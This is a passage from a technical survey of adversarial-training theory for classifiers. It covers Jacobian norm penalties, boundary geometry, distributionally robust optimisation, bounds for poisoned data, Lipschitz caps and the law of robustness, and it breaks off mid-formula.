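With more than two classes, the loss gradient also misses some directions. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi point out that penalising it limits the steepness of only one combination of scores, weighted by the predicted probabilities minus the label. Suppose a picture of a cat gets probabilities of 0.6 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.2 for "fox". A perturbation that raises the dog score and lowers the fox score by the same amount does not change the loss to first order, but if it is large enough, it raises the dog score above the cat score.

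### The attack as power iteration

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, avoid these problems by measuring the change in all the scores directly. They use the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of partial derivatives of the scores with respect to the input. In a ReLU network each unit is either on or off at a given input, and as long as no unit switches, the scores are an exactly linear function of the input:

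F(x + δ) = F(x) + J(x)δ.

The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a linear region. Within it, the local Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of J, the largest factor by which J can stretch a perturbation. If we measure both the perturbation and the change in scores in l2, this is the spectral norm, which power iteration computes as follows.

1. Start from a random direction v.
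2. Multiply v by J and scale the result to length 1. Call it u.
3. Multiply u by the transpose of J and scale the result to length 1. This is the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

If J stretches the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, each round multiplies the ratio of v's first coordinate to its second by 9. If the coordinates start equal, the ratio is 9 to 1 after one round and 81 to 1 after two, so v quickly turns towards the direction that J stretches most.

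Projected gradient descent can do the same calculation. Let the attack maximise ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖, the size of the change in the scores. Running the network forward gives this change, which is Jδ. Running it backward gives the gradient with respect to δ, which is the transpose of J times the change scaled to length 1. If the attack's step is extremely large, the new gradient overwhelms the old perturbation, and the projection shrinks the result to length ε. The perturbation is then always ε times the current v of power iteration. Once the attack has found the worst perturbation, training that adds this change to the ordinary loss minimises

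loss(F(x), y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ = loss(F(x), y) + λε · ‖J(x)‖,

where ‖J(x)‖ is the operator norm. This is ordinary training with a penalty on the local Lipschitz constant of the scores at each training input.

Roth and colleagues prove the equivalence for l1, l2 and l∞ norms on both the input and the scores, under four conditions. The network must be piecewise linear, the whole ball of radius ε must lie within one linear region, the attack must maximise a norm of the change in scores, and its step size must tend to infinity. For some pairs of norms, such as l∞ for the input and l2 for the scores, computing the operator norm is NP-hard. The theorem also covers these pairs because it equates the steps of the two procedures, and both may miss the worst perturbation in the same way.

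Ordinary adversarial training breaks the third condition because its attack maximises cross-entropy. The backward pass therefore starts from the predicted probabilities minus the label, rather than from the scaled change in scores. The attack follows the direction that most reduces the predicted probability of the labelled class, which need not be the direction that J stretches most. Ordinary adversarial training also computes its loss only on the perturbed input, instead of adding a separate penalty to the loss on the original input.

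TRADES is closer to the theorem because its second term compares the predictions at two inputs without using the label. With two classes and a small change Δs in the score difference, that term is approximately p(1 − p)(Δs)²/2, where p is the predicted probability of one class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so TRADES also penalises steep scores much less where the network is confident.

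The condition about linear regions is hard to meet in a large network, where even a small change to the input can switch some units on or off. Roth and colleagues expect the match to hold approximately wherever the Jacobian stays nearly constant, and their measurements of adversarially trained networks support this up to the radius used in training. They leave open a proof that covers several regions, because the effect of crossing between regions depends on the particular weights.

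Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, regularised networks using perturbations computed from a linearisation of the network. The resulting networks matched 40-step adversarial training up to a relative l2 radius of 0.012, or 1.2 per cent of the input's size, and three-step training up to 0.02, but fell behind at larger radii. These results give a rough idea of how far the linear approximation extends.

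Even where the theorem holds exactly, it concerns only the Jacobian at the data. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal robust classifier that is constant within each class's region and changes sharply in the gaps between regions. Its Jacobian is zero at every example, so the penalty is zero, but its global Lipschitz constant is very large.

### The length of the decision boundary

For error rates instead of losses, there is an exact result that needs neither a small radius nor a linear approximation. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, consider every possible way of dividing the input space between two classes. For each of them, the error under attack splits in the same way as in the derivation of TRADES:

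error under attack = ordinary error + share of the data that is correct and within ε of the boundary.

The last term divided by ε is the "nonlocal" boundary length mentioned earlier, which gives more weight to places with more data. Suppose the data fill a square of side 1 evenly, and a straight boundary across the middle classifies every example correctly. If ε is 0.01, the points within ε of the boundary make up 2% of the data, so the error under attack is 2%. If the true classes meet along a zigzag of 45-degree lines, an accurate boundary has length 1.41, and the error under attack is about 2.8%. Straightening the boundary would reduce the penalty but misclassify the examples between the straight line and the zigzag. A boundary down the middle of a gap in the data more than 2ε wide incurs no penalty, whatever its length.

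For a classifier that only outputs 0 or 1, this penalty is the counterpart of the average gradient. When Bungert and colleagues allow outputs in between, the boundary length becomes a total variation, which adds up the lengths of the boundaries at every threshold from 0 to 1. In the earlier example of a function that rises from 0 to 1, every threshold has exactly one boundary point, whether the rise is gradual or sudden. Penalising the length of the boundary therefore does not limit how steeply the output changes across it.

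With a finite training set, the result also shows when adversarial training on the error rate will fit a wrong label. If every two examples with different labels are at least 2ε apart, a classifier can assign each example's label to the whole ball of radius ε around it. It then makes no errors under attack on the training set and fits every wrong label. Suppose instead that a mislabelled example has three correctly labelled neighbours less than 2ε away, and that none of the four is this close to any other example with a different label. Each neighbour's ball overlaps that of the mislabelled example, so at least one of the two must count as an error under attack. Keeping the wrong label therefore leads to three errors instead of one. A large enough radius can thus prevent the classifier from fitting a wrong label that has correctly labelled neighbours, but a small radius cannot, much as in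 linear regression.

As ε shrinks to zero, the penalty becomes so weak that it affects only the choice between equally accurate classifiers. Bungert and Stinson prove that, under mild conditions, adversarial training approaches a Bayes classifier, one with the lowest possible ordinary error, and that it selects one with the shortest weighted boundary among the Bayes classifiers. In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a line and both labels are equally likely between −1 and 1, so any threshold in that stretch is equally accurate. The data density is 4/16 within the stretch, 3/16 to its left and 5/16 to its right. Adversarial training selects the threshold at −1, next to the sparsest data.

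If the Bayes classifier is unique, the remaining question is how far adversarial training moves its boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that it moves a smooth boundary by a distance of at most order ε and one with corners by at most order √ε. Their version for finite data requires a number of examples that grows like ε^(−Cd), where d is the number of input entries and C is between 1.5 and 3. With only ten entries and ε = 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constant factors, so the bound is of no practical use for images. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, show that a modified form of adversarial training moves the boundary approximately as a weighted mean curvature flow, which smooths out bends and so shortens the boundary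 locally.

### Networks with two layers

These geometric results allow any classifier, including ones that no network of reasonable size could represent. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They minimise the sum of the ordinary loss, ε times the total variation, and weight decay. This objective coincides with adversarial training for the absolute-error loss and is, in their words, "loosely equivalent" to it in general.

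In their theorem, the number of examples n and the number of hidden units grow while ε and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. For example, there may be n hidden units, with ε and the weight decay both equal to n^(−1/3). The trained networks then approach, at least along a subsequence, a function with the lowest possible ordinary loss that also minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖\* + α · (complexity of f).

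Here f is the network's own output, so its steepness is no longer hidden by the loss flattening when the network is confident. The complexity of f is the smallest weight decay penalty of any network, possibly infinitely wide, that can represent f, and α is the limiting ratio of the weight decay to ε.

The first term is again an average, but the second limits the global Lipschitz constant. A hidden unit with input weights w and output weight a has a slope of at most |a|‖w‖₂, which is never more than (a² + ‖w‖₂²)/2. This bound is the unit's contribution to the weight decay, so the total weight decay is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm. The theorem's global control therefore comes from weight decay, which practitioners often use alongside adversarial training. The theorem assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input region, so it does not describe the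 large empty areas between real images.

### No bound away from the data

A low Lipschitz constant limits how much an attack can raise the loss. Cross-entropy changes by at most √2 times the l2 change in the scores, so if the scores have Lipschitz constant L, an l2 perturbation of size ε raises the loss by at most √2·Lε. However, a low loss under attack does not guarantee a low Lipschitz constant. For any classifier, adding a narrow bump to one score in a region more than ε from every training example leaves the adversarial training loss unchanged. The bump can be arbitrarily steep, so the global Lipschitz constant has no upper limit.

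No proof can therefore derive a bound on the global Lipschitz constant from a low adversarial training loss alone. The theorems show only that adversarial training penalises average steepness near the training examples, and with cross-entropy this penalty fades where the network is confident. A new image usually lies more than ε from every training image, so only measurements can show whether the network is also flat there.

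## Proofs about shifted distributions, and the guarantee for poisoned data

Adversarial training prepares a model for an adversary who moves every input a little, but a poisoning adversary usually changes a few training examples a great deal. Distributionally robust optimisation covers both cases because it limits how far the data move as a whole. Adversarial training and Lipschitz regularisation are the two extremes of this family of methods, and Lipschitz regularisation comes with a guarantee for models trained on poisoned data.

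### The worst distribution within reach

Distributionally robust optimisation treats the n training examples as a probability distribution with a mass of 1/n on each example. It chooses the weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over all distributions within distance ρ of the training data of the expected loss ].

The distance between two distributions is usually the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the mass of one must move, at minimum, to form the other. Its order, p, determines how the individual distances moved are combined. Suppose an adversary moves one of two training examples by 2 and leaves the other in place. At order 1 the Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved, which is 1. At order 2 it is the root mean square, about 1.41, and at order ∞ it is the largest distance, 2. A few long moves therefore increase the Wasserstein distance much less at order 1 than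 at order ∞.

Suppose first that the adversary can change inputs but not labels. At order ∞, it can move no part of an example's mass further than ρ. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, show that the worst expected loss is then found by taking the highest loss within ρ of each training example and averaging these values. Minimising this average is adversarial training with ε = ρ.

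At order 1, only the average distance moved is limited. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the input. Moving some mass by a distance d raises its loss by at most Ld, so an average movement of ρ raises the expected loss by at most ρL. Lipschitz regularisation applied to the loss minimises the resulting upper bound, average loss + ρL.

If every example moves by at most ε, the average movement is also at most ε. An order-1 adversary can therefore do everything that the adversary in adversarial training can do, and more. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, prove the resulting chain in a very general setting:

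adversarial training loss at radius ε ≤ worst expected loss at order 1 ≤ average loss + εL.

A low value of the Lipschitz-regularised objective thus guarantees a low loss under attack. The chain does not guarantee the converse, which is consistent with the earlier example of a steep bump far from the data.

### When the Lipschitz penalty is exact

Cranko and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, the last two quantities in the chain are equal if the loss is a convex function of the input, as it is in logistic regression. With weights (1, −2) and an l∞ limit, the logistic loss has a Lipschitz constant of 3, but its slope gets close to 3 only where the model is badly wrong. The adversary can still exploit that slope by splitting an example and moving a tiny share of its mass so far towards the wrong side of the boundary that the slope is about 3 for nearly the whole distance.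 For ρ = 0.1, the rise in expected loss approaches 0.3, whatever the margins are. Adversarial training with the same radius barely raises the loss on examples that the model fits confidently. This explains why the penalty is outside the logarithm in weight decay but inside it in adversarial training.

Xu and colleagues' theorem on support vector machines assumes that no linear boundary separates the training data, because their adversary can only move whole examples. Splitting examples also makes this assumption unnecessary, because an adversary that can move a small share of an example far away can always reach the steepest part of the hinge loss.

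With squared loss, splitting makes the adversary too strong. If it moves a share m of the mass by ρ/m, the average movement is ρ, but the expected loss rises by roughly m·(‖w‖\*ρ/m)² = ‖w‖\*²ρ²/m, which grows without limit as m shrinks. This is why Stefansson and colleagues leave out all orders below 2.

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in the input, so the Lipschitz penalty can be far too large. Suppose the loss is zero up to a distance of 1 from every example, then rises to 1 over the next 0.01. L is then 100, and for ρ = 0.1 the penalty ρL is 10. But the adversary can move only about a tenth of the mass that far, which raises the expected loss by about 0.1.

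Cranko and colleagues bound this gap using the loss's convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds the loss. If the loss has an upper limit and the inputs can take any value, the envelope is flat, and the bound allows a gap as large as the whole penalty. In a simulation with 100 random functions built from Gaussian kernels, the loss under attack was close to the Lipschitz-regularised loss. These smooth functions are an easy test, however, and trained networks may have much larger gaps.

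### How each penalty weighs steep and flat points

For a small radius, one formula covers every order. By the first-order expansion used earlier for networks, moving example i by a distance tᵢ raises its loss by about gᵢtᵢ, where gᵢ is the dual norm of the loss gradient there. The adversary divides its movement among the examples to make the average of gᵢtᵢ as large as possible. Gao and colleagues prove that

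worst expected loss ≈ average loss + ρ · (average of gᵢ^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

At order ∞, q is 1, every example moves by the full ρ, and the penalty is the average gradient norm. At order 2, q is 2, examples move in proportion to their gradient norms, and the penalty is the root mean square of those norms. At order 1, q is infinite, the adversary uses its whole budget on the examples with the largest gradients, and the penalty is the largest gradient norm.

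Suppose the gradient norm is 0.1 at 99% of the points and 10 at the remaining 1%. The average is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.2, and the root mean square is √(0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 100), or about 1.0. The table also gives the penalties after training halves one group of gradients.

| Limit on movement | Penalty per unit of radius | After halving the steep 1% | After halving the other 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
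| Every point (order ∞, adversarial training) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Root mean square (order 2) | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Average (order 1, Lipschitz penalty) | 10 | 5 | 10 |

In this example, adversarial training benefits as much from flattening the typical points as from flattening the steep ones, whereas the Lipschitz penalty falls only if the steepest points become flatter. The difference in steepness can be large in real networks. Finlay, Calder and colleagues measured an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network whose largest loss gradient was about 45 times the average.

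The approximation requires the radius to shrink to zero as the training set grows. At order 2 and above, the loss must also be differentiable, with a gradient that does not change too abruptly, but a ReLU network is not differentiable where one of its units switches on or off. At order 1, the loss must have a finite Lipschitz constant L, and the data must have a continuous density over the input space. The proof relies on some data eventually landing where the loss is steepest, so that the largest gradient at any training point approaches L. Images leave most of the input space empty, so L may be far larger than the gradient at any of them.

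### A guarantee for poisoned data

Distributionally robust optimisation usually assumes that the training data are clean and that the adversary acts later. In *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, Farokhi (2020) instead assumes that an adversary has already poisoned the training data and that the clean distribution is nearby. A model that does well under the worst nearby distribution must therefore also do well on clean data.

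Let β be the probability that a training example is poisoned, and let W be the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the poison's distribution and the clean distribution. Let γ be the probability that the guarantee fails because of an unlucky sample. The argument has four steps.

1. The training examples come from a mixture with a share 1 − β of clean data and a share β of poison. To turn the mixture into the clean distribution, leave the clean share in place and move the poison. This costs at most βW.
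2. The finite training set differs from the mixture by a sampling error s. With probability at least 1 − γ, s is below a known formula that depends on γ and on the number of examples.
3. Distances add up at worst, so the training set lies within s + βW of the clean distribution.
4. Moving data by an average distance d changes the expected loss by at most Ld.

It follows that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

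expected loss on clean data ≤ average loss on the poisoned training data + L·(s + βW).

Here L must account for changes to both the input and the label. Farokhi's main theorems use β for both the poisoned share of the data and the probability of failure, so a guarantee for 3% poison would have to come with 97% confidence. These are separate quantities in the lemma behind the theorems, and nothing in the argument requires them to be equal.

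Suppose 3% of the data are poisoned, W is 20 and L is 0.5. Ignoring sampling error, the loss on clean data exceeds the training loss by at most 0.5 × 0.03 × 20 = 0.3. If the training loss is 0.2, the clean loss is at most 0.5. With L = 5 and the same training loss, the bound on the clean loss would be 3.2, which is useless because a two-class model that always gives both classes equal probability has a loss of 0.69.

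The margin guarantee for perturbed inputs does not extend to poisoned data because poison changes the model. Farokhi's bound avoids this problem because it holds for all models at once, including the one trained on the poisoned data. The bound also suggests training the model by minimising the average loss plus ρL, with ρ = s + βW. This is Lipschitz regularisation, with a strength that depends on how much poison there is and how far it lies from clean data, neither of which the trainer knows in practice.

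The guarantee does not extend to adversarial training at its usual radii. If 3% of the examples are poisoned and each lies 20 away from where it belongs, moving them back is a shift of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 at order 1, √0.03 × 20 = 3.5 at order 2 and the full 20 at order ∞. Adversarial training would need a perturbation radius of 20 to include that shift, and at that radius it would probably learn nothing. Adversarial training with radius ε does give a guarantee if an adversary has altered every training picture by at most ε and left the labels alone. Restoring the originals is then one of the perturbations it considers, so the adversarial training loss on the poisoned pictures is an upper limit on the model's average loss on the originals.

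Farokhi tested the penalty on linear models for three datasets, using half of each for training. In 1,599 records of red wines, he replaced the measurements of some wines with random noise or set their quality scores to 10, the top of the scale. In 506 records of Boston house prices, he replaced inputs with noise, and in 48,842 census records, he reversed the income label. The regularised wine models predicted the test data clearly better than the unregularised one once the poisoned share was large enough, but did worse without poison. Regularisation also helped against poison in the other two datasets.

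These experiments support the general idea more than the bound. Farokhi tried several penalty strengths instead of computing one from β and W, and he corrupted records without searching for the most harmful changes. His penalty for linear regression omits the effect of the label. When all the weights are zero, the penalty gives L = 0, although changing a label still changes the squared error. The bound therefore does not cover his experiment with altered wine scores.

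### Where the guarantee is weak

Apart from constants, the sampling error falls as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of entries in each, so it shrinks extremely slowly when d is large. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this factor is 0.9965, which means the sampling error is less than half a per cent smaller than with a single image. Even for the wine data, with about 800 training records of 12 numbers each, the factor is 0.57. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) points out that halving the error takes 2^d times as many examples. For the images, 2^d has 925 digits. No better rate is possible for data distributions in general.

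A useful bound only has to control the losses of the models under consideration, so the training set does not have to resemble the clean distribution in every respect. For linear models whose weights stay within fixed limits, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove a bound with a radius that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so quadrupling n roughly halves the radius. Their proof does not cover neural networks or poisoned data.

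Another way to avoid the sampling error is to compare the poisoned training set with the original. If an adversary moved a share β of the examples by an average distance D, the average loss on the original set exceeds the average loss on the poisoned set by at most LβD, with no sampling term. This makes the 0.3 in the example meaningful for the training set, but it doesn't bound the loss on new data.

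A more serious weakness is that the bound applies only to the average loss. Suppose an adversary wants one particular malicious file to pass a filter. If the model's loss on that file rises to 10 and the file is one of 10,000 test inputs, the average loss rises by only 0.001. A limit of 0.3 on the average is far too loose to rule out such an attack. The bound is even weaker against a backdoor, because inputs with the trigger hardly ever occur in clean data and so barely affect the average. Experiments on poisoned training data are needed to show whether Lipschitz regularisation hinders these attacks in practice.

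### A price for changing a label

Farokhi's distance treats the label as an ordinary number. If a program numbers ten classes from 0 to 9, mistaking class 0 for class 9 then counts as nine times as large a change as mistaking it for class 1, although the numbering is arbitrary. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, set an explicit price instead. The distance between two examples is the distance between their inputs, plus κ if their labels differ. At order 1 and for a linear score w·x, they prove that the worst expected loss is

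average loss + λρ + average of max(0, m − λκ).

Here m is an example's margin, and λ is the number, no smaller than ‖w‖\*, that makes the total smallest.

The last term comes from flipped labels. Flipping the label of an example with margin m raises its logistic loss by exactly m and uses κ of the adversary's budget. Moving inputs raises the loss by at most ‖w‖\* per unit of budget, so flipping is more effective when m is greater than κ‖w‖\*. With weights (1, −2), an l∞ limit and κ = 1, this happens at margins above 3. The adversary would flip an example with margin 10 early on, whereas adversarial training on inputs hardly penalises it. The term therefore discourages very confident predictions. It does not find wrong labels or reduce their influence, because a mislabelled example keeps its full loss when the model's prediction disagrees with the given label.

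As κ grows, the last term disappears and λ approaches ‖w‖\*, which leaves logistic regression with the usual penalty on the weights. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues conclude that using this penalty means implicitly assuming that the labels are correct. With an infinite κ, the adversary cannot undo a flipped label, and if the flips have changed the number of examples in each class, no ball of finite radius contains the clean data. If κ is finite, a radius of βκ is enough to undo flips in a share β of the data, which is 0.03 for 3% of the labels and κ = 1.

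For flipped labels, however, the size of the scores matters more directly than their steepness. Suppose an adversary flips a share β of the labels in a two-class training set without changing the inputs, and let G be the largest score gap between the classes on any training example. Each flip changes that example's loss by at most G, so the average loss on the correct labels exceeds the average loss on the given labels by at most βG. A network can reach this limit. If it fits all the labels with a gap of 10, including the 3% that are wrong, its training loss is almost zero and its loss on the correct labels is about 0.3. The Lipschitz constant does not appear in this calculation, and lowering it helps only indirectly, by limiting how much the scores can vary between inputs.

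The bound for neural networks in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* has the same feature. For a loss with slope at most 1, the penalty is ρ times the larger of c/κ and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. If the network's output stays between −1 and 1, c is 2, so c/κ is 8 at κ = 0.25. Once the product of the layers' constants is below 8, making the network flatter no longer lowers the penalty.

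Using a finite penalty κ for changing a label improved accuracy in experiments. In the 2015 work, setting κ to 1 instead of infinity raised the test accuracy of models trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from 95.7% to 96.7% for telling 5 from 6, and from 94.6% to 95.1% for telling 4 from 9. On three small medical and radar datasets, the gains were between 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points. Later tests by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues used support vector machines trained on 500 digits. Among the linear models, κ = 0.25 gave the highest accuracy. With κ chosen from the training data, accuracy for telling 3 from 8 rose from 95.2% to 97.0% with a polynomial kernel, but only from 97.0% to 97.2% with a Gaussian kernel. None of these digit experiments added wrong labels, so the gains may come from less confident predictions in general and are only indirect evidence of protection against label noise.

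## Proofs that fitting wrong labels makes a classifier steep

The bound for flipped labels in the last section does not contain the Lipschitz constant, but fitting wrong labels can still force a classifier to be steep. Suppose a binary classifier's score should be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a mislabelled example lies at distance 0.5 from a correctly labelled example of the same true class. If the classifier fits both labels exactly, its score changes by 2 over a distance of 0.5, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2/0.5 = 4.

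A cap below 4 rules this out. With a cap of 2, the two scores can differ by at most 1. Training could then produce +1 at the correct example and 0 at the mislabelled one, which leaves the wrong label unfitted and so gives some protection against it. But it could also produce +0.5 and −0.5, which fits both labels with half the intended margin and gives no protection.

### A cap alone does not stop memorisation

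Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that capping the Lipschitz constant does not restrict which labels a classifier can fit, because dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant leaves every prediction unchanged. For any finite set of distinct training inputs, let s be the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. If every example in one class scores s/2 and every example in the other scores −s/2, no two scores differ by more than the distance between their examples, so some 1-Lipschitz function takes these values. In the two-point example, the scores would be 0.25 and −0.25.

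Béthune and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing every training label with a random one. A 1-Lipschitz network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units fitted 99.9% of the random labels. Its accuracy on other images was 1%, the same as guessing. When trained with a different loss that favours larger margins, the network fitted 99.8% of the labels, and for 91% of the training images it provably kept the random label under every l2 perturbation of up to about 0.14.

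Whether a network with a capped Lipschitz constant fits a wrong label depends on how much doing so lowers the loss. Béthune and colleagues use the logistic loss but multiply the network's score by a temperature τ first. A temperature of 10 with a cap of 1 is therefore equivalent to the ordinary logistic loss with a cap of 10.

Suppose three correctly labelled examples with y = +1 lie at one point, and a fourth example of the same class, mislabelled −1, lies 0.5 away. Minimising the total loss under the cap gives these scores:

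| Temperature τ | Score at the three correct examples | Score at the mislabelled example | Wrong label fitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 0.74 | No |
| 10 | 0.31 | −0.19 | Yes |

The switch happens at τ = 2 log 5, or about 3.2. With ten correct neighbours instead of three, it happens at about 5.9. With only one correct neighbour, nothing distinguishes the correct label from the wrong one, and training fits both at any temperature. The hinge loss behaves similarly. With a required margin of 1, the 1-Lipschitz score doesn't fit the wrong label in the table's example, but with a margin of 0.25 it fits all four labels.

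A low temperature can also stop the network from fitting correct but unusual examples. In a toy problem where each class had a large cluster with 90% of its data and a small one with 10%, Béthune and colleagues found that a low temperature made the network ignore the small clusters. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, lowering τ from 8 to 0.25 reduced accuracy from 62.8% to 40.6%.

### The law of robustness

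Even when no two examples are close together, a model with too few parameters has to be steep to fit noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove this for regression with labels between −1 and 1. There are n training inputs with d entries each, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known, which is also the lowest mean squared error that any function can reach on new data. A model whose training error is below σ² must have fitted some of the noise. If it has p parameters and its training error is below σ² by an amount h, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

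(h/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithms. The proof has four main steps, which are easiest to follow when the labels are random and the model fits them exactly.

1. On many high-dimensional distributions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes almost the same value at almost every input. The probability that it differs from its average by t or more is at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c depends on the distribution. This property is called isoperimetry.
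2. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random. A function chosen before seeing the data can be close to +1 at most inputs or close to −1 at most inputs, but not both. The probability that it fits all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. Among N such functions, the probability that at least one fits the labels is at most N times as large.
4. A model with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. It is therefore likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which means that L is at least about √(nd/p).

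MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 training images, each with d = 784 pixels. For a model with p = 1,000,000 parameters, √(nd/p) is about 6.9. With 60,000 parameters, one per example, it is 28, and it falls to 1 at about 47 million parameters. These numbers show only how the bound scales, because an explicit version of the proof includes a factor of 1/100 and the Lipschitz constant refers to rescaled inputs rather than raw pixel values.

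The steepness in this law comes from having too few parameters. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, so a function can fit any labels by placing a smooth bump of the right height around each point, with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for this, which is 47.1 million for a dataset the size of MNIST. The law therefore gives no reason to expect wrong labels to make a sufficiently large network steep, though it doesn't guarantee that a large network will be flat.

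### Assumptions behind the law

The law concerns the global Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data exactly even if its average squared gradient is exponentially small, because it can be steep where there are almost no data. Adversarial training with a small radius penalises average steepness, so the law does not show that this penalty prevents a model from fitting noise.

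The proof also requires the parameters to have limited size and the model's output to change smoothly with them. Otherwise a single parameter with enough digits could encode any function. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the weights for two-layer networks with ReLU or another piecewise-linear activation. Such a network with m hidden units has about md parameters, so the bound is roughly √(n/m), which Shmalo proves up to one logarithmic factor. Shmalo's proof limits how sharply the function can bend at the kinks, where each hidden unit makes the slope jump. Kinks in different places cannot cancel each other, so a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot have a jump larger than about 2L. The limit on the weights matters for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that breaks the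 law by using enormous weights and a specially designed activation.

Isoperimetry is the hardest assumption to check for real images. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that isoperimetry improves on a general-purpose concentration bound only for functions with a Lipschitz constant below about √d. Bubeck and Sellke allow mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, and hope that the law holds with a lower "effective" dimension for data that vary in only a few ways. For MNIST they consider effective dimensions between 15 and 150, which would lower the 6.9 to between 0.9 and 3. The law then predicts that a robust MNIST network needs between one and ten million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, partly because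 the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images under l∞ attacks, whereas the law concerns training error and an l2 Lipschitz constant.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, but its bound for arbitrary distributions on a bounded region is only of order n^(1/d). For MNIST, n^(1/d) is 1.014, so the bound hardly grows with the number of examples.

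### Whether robustness carries over to new data

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalisation, which is whether a low loss under attack on the training examples carries over to new ones. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for squared loss. If a model has Lipschitz constant L, an attack of radius ε can increase the error on each example by at most Lε. A model whose training error is below the noise level by h therefore has a training error under attack of at most

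(√(σ² − h) + Lε)².

The model's error on new data cannot be lower than σ², with or without an attack. Suppose σ² = 0.25 and the model fits every noisy label exactly, with L = 2 and ε = 0.1. Its training error under attack is then at most 0.04, while its error on new data is at least 0.25. So a flat model that fits the noise looks much more robust on its training data than it is. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since even a perfect model cannot predict the noise in new labels.

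More and colleagues use the gap to derive lower bounds on L. Over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is still of order n^(1/d), with or without an attack. When they consider only functions with a small loss under attack on the whole data distribution, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius and on how small that loss is. The number of parameters doesn't appear directly in either bound. The second bound is useful only if h exceeds a constant times n^(−1/d), plus smaller terms. At the size of MNIST, n^(−1/d) is 0.986, and h is never more than 1, so the second bound probably has no practical use for images. More and colleagues leave experiments and an extension to cross-entropy for future work.

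### From fitted noise to adversarial errors

A steep score doesn't always mean that an attack can change the prediction. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves a result about predictions rather than scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't affect it. The theorem applies to any classifier that fits every training label, including a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins.

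Suppose k balls of radius ε/2 together contain a share c of the data. Each ball contains at least a share q of the data, and all the data in a ball belong to one class. Each training label has probability η of being flipped, independently of the others. If the number of training examples is at least

log(k/δ) / (ηq),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, an attack of radius ε causes an error on at least a share c of new inputs.

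With that many examples, every ball is likely to contain a mislabelled training example. The classifier fits the wrong label, so it predicts the wrong class there. Any other input in the ball is at most ε away, so an adversary can move it to that example. For 100 balls that each contain 1% of the data, with 1% of labels flipped and δ = 0.05, about 76,000 training examples are enough to make all inputs vulnerable. The classifier can still be accurate on ordinary inputs if it errs only in tiny regions around the mislabelled examples.

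To test this, Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1. They flipped some of the labels and trained a network to fit them all. With little pixel noise, the examples of each digit were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and its error under attack stayed low. With more pixel noise, it did fit them. For some rates of label noise, its error under an l∞ attack of size 0.25 then jumped, while its ordinary test error stayed close to zero. On the full MNIST data, error under attack also rose much faster with label noise than ordinary test error did.

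The theorem's assumptions about balls may not hold for real images. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, remove them. Let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover all possible inputs. If the number of training examples is at least

(8N/η) · log(2N/δ),

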